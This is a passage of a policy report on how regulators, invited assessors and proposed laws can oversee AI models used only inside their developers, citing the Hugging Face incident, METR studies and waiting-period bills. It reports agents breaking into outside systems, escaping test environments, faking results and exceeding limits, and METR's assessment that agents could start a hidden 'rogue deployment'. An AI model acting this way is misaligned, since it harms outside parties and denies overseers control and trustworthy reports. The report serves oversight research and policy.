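Authorities have relied mostly on older laws to investigate. On August 3, attorneys general from 15 states sent OpenAI a joint demand for information, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They also told the company to stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack, according to *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Insurance Journal, 2026). Alabama followed with a subpoena under its consumer protection law. These laws don't depend on how much compute was used to train a model, whether it has been released, or whether it was being tested or deployed, but they only help after something has gone wrong. California's attorney general, the Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission have also opened inquiries. None of the authorities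 appears to have published findings by early December.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account. It is based on six days that two METR staff members and a Redwood Research scientist spent at OpenAI's offices, and it covers only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. Mission Local reported that the investigators had also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company had responded. The report is good evidence of what the agents did, but the public knows about the warnings in May and the decision on June 27 mainly from OpenAI's own disclosures.

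In September, Anthropic announced a broader agreement with METR. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

### How common such cases are

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that by August METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. The Hugging Face incident was therefore not isolated, although most of the others were probably less serious.

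Nobody can turn that count into a rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many agents ran without incident. Anthropic's first review gives a rough figure for one company. Six runs out of 141,006 led to unauthorized access:

141,006 ÷ 6 ≈ 23,500

At a rate of one run in 23,500, a company that runs millions of tests would see many such cases. The figure may also understate the danger of an open connection, because it may include many runs without one. Anthropic looked for such cases only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, so the lack of reports from other developers is weak evidence that their models have not done the same.

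The cases are weaker evidence about ordinary internal work, because in the worst of them developers had told models to hack and had switched off safeguards, which is not how staff normally use a research agent. But the cases show that an internal model can harm outsiders without being released, and that its developer can be slow to find out.

If the agents in the running example had broken into another company while doing AI research, their developer could not describe the incident as a test. Under OpenAI's framework, thousands of agents at work would count as a large-scale internal deployment, and even the company's old monitoring would probably have covered them. The EU's exemption for testing would be harder to claim. In California, however, the developer would have less to report than OpenAI did. At 8 × 10^25 operations, the model is not a frontier model, so the break-in could not be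 a critical safety incident even if someone had been hurt.

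## Who outside the company can check internal models

When only a company's staff use a model, customers cannot complain about it, outside researchers cannot probe it, and rivals cannot compare it with their own, as they can with a released model. Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's Model 2 and OpenAI's research prototype comes from the two companies.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that powerful AI systems differ from ordinary products because they can do harm before release. Delaying a release extends the time in which this can happen. *Beware delaying public deployment* advises companies not to delay release unless they also delay development and internal use. The post was written when Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos from the public for four months.

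### What a regulator must know before it can ask

The circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, in which a regulator needs information about a model to establish its right to that information, is easy to see in California. The example model would escape notice like this:

1. The developer calculates that it used 8 × 10^25 operations, so the model is not a frontier model and the developer doesn't have to mention it to the state.
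2. Only the developer's own records can confirm that figure.
3. The state has no reason to ask for records of a model it has never heard of.

The developer might also have made a mistake. If its count had missed a fifth of the training compute, the true total would be at California's threshold:

(8 × 10^25) ÷ 0.8 = 10^26

New York's register of companies will not show that an internal model exists, and the EU's notification rule helps identify one only if the developer plans to put it on the market.

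Assessors whom the company invites can see the model without first proving that a law covers it. But the company decides what they see, when, and how much they can publish.

### Testing before release

The oldest kind of outside check tests a model that the company is about to release. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints since GPT-4. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that some testers also got models with fewer safeguards or read the models' raw reasoning. By default, the company offered access to models "intended to be public or production-ready", and it provided deeper access when a test needed it.

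The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with that post are stricter about internal models. Testers needed written approval before publishing anything, and their results counted as confidential if the model was still unreleased on the proposed publication date. One excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. A tester who found something alarming in a model that OpenAI never released might therefore never have been free to publish it.

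Governments test unreleased models too. OpenAI wrote in its response to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it had worked with the American and British safety institutes and with private testers, and that outside assessors had received early checkpoints and final candidates of its o3 model. The British institute, now called the UK AI Security Institute, was still testing OpenAI's models in 2026. The institute's tests revealed some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to exceed its limits.

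A government institute can handle secret information and does not depend on AI companies for its income, but the public may still learn little from its work. OpenAI said in its survey response that it reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", but a model that is never released normally has no system card. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #172* that the US government told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations.

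Testing a model shortly before release is also too late to catch some problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. The dates support this. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, one day before a security tool at OpenAI raised the alert about ExploitGym. A pre-release test also would not have covered the prototype, which did most of the damage.

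Apollo Research also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every deployment. Outsiders can test those procedures. In 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, and later a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

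### METR's assessment of four companies

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR then assessed each company's internal use as a whole, without waiting for a model release.

METR assessed whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

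The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could redact information about themselves. Any of them could also have withdrawn without METR telling the public, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and then left.

### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

METR's most detailed study of a single company asked how much AI was accelerating AI research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. Their combined effort was equal to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work:

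2.5 × 11 weeks = 27.5 weeks

They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. The evidence also included staff surveys, Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the capability index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

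| What the estimate is based on | Rate of progress, compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, without the latest internal ones | About 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's models, with the latest internal ones | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

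The first two rows come closest to measuring what outsiders miss. The figure of 1.7 is from the system card for one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Mowshowitz explains that adding recent internal models raises it to 1.9. Measured as acceleration beyond the old pace, the lower figure misses more than a fifth of the total:

(0.9 − 0.7) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 22%

The difference is well within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence about the exact size of the gap. The internal models may matter more for the shape of the trend. Mowshowitz thinks they show that one argument can't be defended, namely that Mythos was a single jump and progress was otherwise as fast as before. He thinks someone who looked only at public models could have made that argument.

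METR offers two explanations for the much lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its progress since then, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The first would mean 1.9 is too high, but under the second it could be about right.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress has doubled, that means Anthropic would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help:

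2 − (0.8 × 1) = 1.2

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025.

The study has serious limits. It mostly measures tasks with clear right answers, but research also involves choosing which problems to work on. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and Anthropic's redactions removed most of the key evidence. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know there is more evidence behind the conclusions, but they can't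 judge how good it is.

Anthropic's concern about helping rivals is a better reason for redactions than protecting its reputation, because faster rivals would make the underlying problem worse. That concern does not seem to apply to a regulator, which does not train frontier models.

Even so, outsiders learned that the private version of the August Risk Report was less certain than the public one that progress had not yet doubled (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). They could not have learned this from Anthropic's own publications. The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

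The difference is small, but Anthropic also set its threshold for dramatic acceleration at two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team's expectations biased the result.

### The assessors inside OpenAI

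Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on September 12 to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. The table is based on those organizations' announcements and on the passages of OpenAI's announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

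| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal workings |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that its own tests may have missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
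| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and past transcripts |

The program covers training and internal use, so these assessors can look at a model much earlier than traditional testers could. How much they can publish varies.

Apollo Research has the clearer right to report on internal use. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one covering internal deployment. OpenAI can ask the team to redact confidential information, but it cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses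 to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, for its assessment pilot with OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it can examine an internal-only model but has agreed not to publish any results about one. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This could be a useful check on OpenAI's management, but the public and regulators learn nothing new about that model.

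Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this work looks a lot like contracting. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

None of these arrangements gives assessors employee-like access, and Transluce says so of its own agreement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that nobody can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards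 for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

The lack of Slack access is a weakness. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's leaders missed the importance of agent messages that one of its teams had already seen. An assessor who could read both groups' discussions might have made the connection, but one limited to selected transcripts and approved interviews would have been much less likely to.

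### What internal audit would add

A company can also set up a permanent internal audit team, which reports directly to the board instead of to the managers whose work it examines. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that internal audit is standard at listed companies and banks. Most AI safety frameworks lacked it in the December 2025 comparison.

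Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. An audit of a model gives the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but its results go out of date fastest, and it may be infeasible for an internal model that changes rapidly. An audit of the surrounding systems tests whether access controls, logging and monitoring work in practice. These systems change more slowly than models, so the results stay useful for longer.

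That second kind of audit looks the most promising for models used internally. Comparing the list of running jobs with the list of monitored ones might have been enough to find Anthropic's long logging failure or OpenAI's unmonitored ExploitGym tests. An auditor would not have needed to understand either company's newest model to find them.

Frequency matters too. If auditors came for a day once a year, at random, the chance that they would arrive during the example model's ten weeks would be about one in five:

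10 ÷ 52 ≈ 19%

They could still examine the records afterward, but no longer prevent harm. Gomez and colleagues also consider quarterly, ad hoc and continuous audits, which would catch more problems but interrupt staff more often.

Organization charts and written policies are fairly safe to share with auditors but reveal little about what agents do. Logs, code and test results are much better evidence, but they would do much more damage if they leaked. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving different auditors different levels of access, having them read sensitive material in a secure room, and limiting how long they can see it and how much they can retrieve. A company could also combine an in-house chief auditor, who sees the most sensitive material, with outside specialists. That protects secrets better than outsourcing the whole audit, but it relies more on someone the company pays.

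The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risk, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It does not require them to use internal auditors.

### Dependence on the companies, and the risk of theft

An assessor that needs a company's money has a reason to go easy on it. The main assessors have mostly dealt with this problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Claude, which it used mainly for data analysis. By August, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either. In 2025, OpenAI offered to pay all its outside testers but did not make payment depend on the results.

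Outside evaluators' dependence on companies for access is harder to avoid. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships affected how it designed the four-company assessment. It set a high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Each choice is reasonable, but together they probably made the report milder than one by an inspector with legal powers.

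Assessors still criticize the companies that give them access. METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's February report on automated research, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. The criticism did not end METR's access, and Anthropic invited it back for a much larger study.

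OpenAI's rules for embedded assessments include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Cooling-off periods normally restrict people from moving straight between an assessor and the company it assesses. They address personal incentives, but a company can still decline to renew an agreement with an assessor it finds troublesome.

The other objection is that each additional person with access gives thieves another possible way in. Assessors are plausible targets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its public infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working on site is a good way to reduce this risk. Transluce's staff will use devices and workspace that OpenAI provides, so they will not need to keep a model or its records on their own systems.

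Anthropic already shares its unredacted Risk Reports widely among its staff, so a few outside assessors would add little to the risk this sharing creates. On-site work may do more harm to the assessors' independence, because it gives the company more control. For example, OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can take disputes about its working conditions to the board's committee.

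### The example model and invited assessors

No assessor would have a right to see the example model. Its developer would have to offer access, and probably wouldn't under OpenAI's 2025 defaults, because it never planned to release the model.

Under an agreement like Transluce's, outsiders could study the model while it was running and warn the board's committee, but could not publish the results. An agreement like Apollo Research's would allow a public report, but if the assessors and the agents started on the same day, the four-month assessment would end about seven weeks after the agents had stopped. METR's study at Anthropic was quicker, taking eleven weeks, and METR published a week later. On that schedule, a report would come out two weeks after the agents had finished.

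A regulator could then learn from the report that the model had existed and ask for its training records, but only if the developer had not redacted the passage that mentioned the model.

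## Proposals to bring internal models under review

An assessor invited by an AI company can warn its board but cannot hold back a model. Several proposals, none of them law and most from the second half of 2026, would instead tie internal use to a specific event: a report, the passing of a set number of days, a public release or a regulator's decision.

### A common standard for risk reports

Delaney and colleagues propose the smallest change, an IAPS standard that would specify what goes into a risk report. Existing rules mostly leave that decision to developers.

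It covers two threat vectors, or routes to harm: a model that misbehaves on its own and an insider who misuses one. For each, the report looks at three risk factors, which are means, motive and opportunity. Delaney and colleagues reason that harm requires all three factors together with at least one of the vectors. The standard lists indicators, the evidence a company should report, for every combination:

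2 vectors × 3 factors = 6 combinations

For the example model, evidence about opportunity might include a list of the training systems that its agents can change. Harm requires means, motive and opportunity, so a company could argue that its model is safe by ruling out just one. Companies will rarely be able to rule out means, because a frontier model is highly capable almost by definition, and motive is hard to establish in a model that might conceal it. Most reports would therefore depend on opportunity, meaning the model's permissions and how it is monitored. This helps auditors, who can check such claims against the company's logs.

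A report doesn't stop a company from using a model. The company also decides when a model is "substantially more capable or riskier" and so needs a report, and it can't report on a model its safety staff have overlooked. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay that builds on the IAPS guide, warns that companies may never evaluate some internal variants of public models, such as those a small team uses for safety research.

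The essay proposes an inventory of every internal model. It would cover models built for internal work such as AI research, unfiltered models, versions with extra abilities in fields like cybersecurity, and "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave in order to study the behavior. An automated process would pick out the models that need full evaluation, based on what they can do, which systems they can access and what a thief could do with them. A company could use AI for this sorting, but it would have to watch for models colluding with one another.

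An inventory would make the reports more complete, but it would not give anyone the power to act on them. The better argument for the standard is that it is cheap and fits existing duties.

### A waiting period before research use

A waiting period would give staff time to test a model before it starts work. Under the rule that annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes:

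1. The developer saves a checkpoint and sends an auditor its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights.
2. For a set number of days, staff may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.
3. Training can continue in the meantime, but staff can't use a later checkpoint until it has completed its own wait.
4. In an emergency, the auditor can clear one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

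The rule covers a family of models as soon as any checkpoint in it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its waiting period. It sets a minimum level of capability to exempt harmless models, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

Comparing each model with the last one to finish its wait prevents small changes from adding up unnoticed, which was the problem in Kwon and Casper's example of a model that changes daily. A developer could still fine-tune its model every day, but its staff would always be using a version at least 10 days old. But the fingerprint identifies only the weights, so it would stay the same if the developer let the same checkpoint launch training runs without approval, and no new wait would begin.

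The rule deliberately does not block training. According to annawang, blocking it would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing. Research methods would also keep improving during the delay, so the next training run could bring a larger jump in capability.

Amodei's version would restrict only one use of a model. For 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to help improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the period substantially. Staff could apparently use the model for security work or legal research from the first day. This would interfere less with ordinary work than restricting the whole model, but it would be harder to enforce, because code that speeds up a data pipeline may also improve the next model.

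Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legislation to include five elements: the wait, risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and measures to pace the frontier. Companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or deploying it internally.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of investor pressure to keep pace. Fourteen days, or ten business days, is also short for testing. The EU's Code of Practice, as *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes it, gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks.

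### What a wait costs

The cost depends on how good the company's previous model is, because research continues with that model during the wait. Suppose the company in the running example finishes its model on September 1, and that with its previous model it does research at 80% of the new model's pace. Each day of waiting then costs a fifth of a day:

research time lost = days of waiting × (1 − 0.8)

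| Wait | Agents start AI research | Ten weeks of use end | Research time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | September 1, 2026 | November 10, 2026 | None |
| 14 days | September 15, 2026 | November 24, 2026 | 2.8 days |
| 60 days | October 31, 2026 | January 9, 2027 | 12 days |
| 90 days | November 30, 2026 | February 8, 2027 | 18 days |

Twelve days is a modest price for two months of testing. But the loss recurs with each new model. If an equally large improvement arrived every 60 days, a company with a 60-day wait would always be one model behind, and over a year it would lose:

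365 × 0.2 = 73 days

In more detailed estimates, the total delay is also longer than a single wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reports similar results for earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he stresses that these are medians of very wide ranges and calls the assumption that the rule would apply to every incremental improvement generous. Both sets of estimates come from the same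 organization's modeling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Critics of the waiting period mostly object that it is too weak. In an earlier essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock point out that the proposed wait would buy far less. In their 60-day case, each day of waiting produces about 2.1 days of delay. If that ratio held for longer waits, a year's delay would require about six months of waiting:

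365 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 174 days

The AI Futures Project has floated a much longer lag, under which only models trained at least nine months earlier could assist AI research.

A waiting period could do more than delay dangerous capabilities if companies spent it on testing and repairs. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that this pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, or slightly more, because research continues in the meantime. But Amodei says the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

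### Release as the condition for research use

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes that AI companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Outsiders could then examine the models that help build the next generation, and a company would gain less by keeping its best model to itself.

Anthropic's record gives a sense of how much the rule would change. From late February to late September 2026, its best internal model led its best public one by an average of about 5 points on the company's capability index, by Brinton's calculation. Mowshowitz equated Model 2's lead of 1.5 points over Mythos 5 with about a month of progress. At that rate, the average gap was worth more than three months:

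5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 3.3 months

Both numbers are rough, but a gap of this size suggests that parity would slow research more than a 14-day wait would.

The main danger is that parity would hasten release, because a company with a model that could speed up its research would have a new reason to release that model before the safeguards against outside misuse were ready. With Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic would have had to either stop using the model for research or release it to the attackers the company was worried about. A company might also comply in name only, by offering a model at a price that almost nobody would pay.

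The rule also treats the risks of public release and internal use as the same. A model that finds software flaws may be dangerous if released publicly but manageable among a few trusted engineers, while a model that is safe as a chatbot may be dangerous once it can alter training runs.

*Beware delaying public deployment* advises delaying release only together with development and internal use. This partly answers the objection, because the parity rule would permit such a delay. But the company would have to choose between releasing early and slowing its research, and competition would push it toward release. The rule would work much better if someone else decided when a model was safe enough to release.

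*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes a milder rule based on the same comparison, under which any internal model that poses more risk than the company's leading public model would get stronger security by default. The rule gives the company little reason to rush a release, but it protects mainly against theft and does not slow research.

### The bills in Congress

In early December 2026, three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the proposals differ considerably in how they treat internal use.

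As Kwon and Casper point out, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 directs evaluators to look for scheming and loss of control, but its definition of "deploy" excludes the purely internal models where those risks are typical. A year later, the bill's sponsors, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on AI legislation, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

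Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is the strictest release rule in any of the bills, but a model that was never released would apparently not need approval. If approval were slow, companies might also use their models internally for longer while they waited.

The FRONTIER Act differs from its predecessor, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, whereas most state definitions do. Theft of an internal model's weights could therefore have counted even if nobody was hurt. But the draft left out models that deceive their developers to evade controls, which the state laws include.

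Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, describes a power to suspend a model's "development or deployment", which could stop a model that never leaves the company. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

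Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organizations to verify companies' work. Obernolte has not formally joined it. A power to block models is harder to use without a standard, because a company can dispute every decision about what counts as too dangerous.

Only the SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal deployment. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the bill on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)) and later a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve, restrict what goes into developing them, or require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight".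 Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

The draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. Maloy is its only Republican backer.

A regulator would need enough capable staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a similar plan, argues that a requirement for government clearance is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. Covering internal deployments would make this harder, since companies use some models they never release. But the institute counts only about five frontier developers, and suggests that having the government test models could be faster and more independent than building a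 private assessment industry from scratch.

### Objections to regulating internal use

Some critics suspect that AI companies want regulation out of self-interest. Scientific American reported that Anthropic called for a pause just days after confidentially filing to go public, and that skeptics read such announcements as business strategy. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers strengthened the suspicion. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft, as *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported.

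The charge fits that draft better than it fits Amodei's November plan, which would let the government block Anthropic's own training runs and internal deployments. Rules for the most capable internal models would also apply mainly to the few largest developers, so they would hinder newcomers less than a general licensing system would. Critics still have good reason to watch for companies gaining too much influence by writing the standards themselves.

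Ordinary research could also suffer. Amodei points out that AI companies have for years used models for mundane tasks, such as writing code to filter data or making calculations on their chips more efficient. A rule against using AI to improve AI would prohibit much of this work. annawang's rule would exempt most of it, because the rule applies only above a minimum level of capability. Researchers who need the newest model would still bear the burden. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies survey their staff before tightening controls, because staff have to work under them.

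The objection about China is more serious, because a rule that slowed only American companies could make them lose their lead. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, Kaplan similarly said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors continued (Fortune, 2026). Legislation would only partly address this objection, because it would bind every American developer but not China.

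Lifland accepts that the lead matters but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and signal seriousness to China, then try to negotiate. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

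The disagreement depends mostly on how long it would take to learn to build superintelligence safely. If a few extra months would be enough, the proposed wait is a reasonable use of part of the lead, but if it would take many years, the wait is useful mainly as practice for stronger limits.

Compliance is difficult to verify even under a domestic rule. Matching hashes prove that two sets of weights are identical, but the auditor must be able to compute the hash from the model that is actually running. Otherwise, a company could file one model and use another. Checking what a model is used for is harder still, because the auditor would need to know what thousands of agents were working on. Embedded evaluators with access to job records could probably catch large violations but could easily miss small ones.

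An agreement with China would be harder to check because neither side could rely on the other's auditors. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that the technical verification tools are not ready to deploy. So a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools could let the data centers run again under agreed limits.

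### The example model under the proposals

The table assumes that each proposal is in force and that its definitions cover the model. The waiting periods depend on capability, so they could apply even though the model used fewer than 10^26 operations.

| Proposal | What happens to the example model |
|---|---|
| IAPS reporting standard | The company writes a risk report when internal use begins, and the agents can start |
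| annawang's waiting period | The company tests the model for 10 to 90 days before any other use |
| Amodei's waiting period | The agents can do other work, but no research on future frontier models for 60 to 90 days |
| Brinton's parity rule | The agents can't do AI research unless the company releases the model |
| MONITOR Act | Nothing, because the company never seeks to release it |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | No binding federal standard applies, though the government might be able to block the model |
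| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test the model first, and CAISI may require human oversight of the research |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to bring this model under review, but its main provisions would not take effect until 18 months after Congress passed it. In that time, the company could complete seven ten-week projects in a row without a mandatory test, unless the Commerce Secretary used the emergency powers to stop one.
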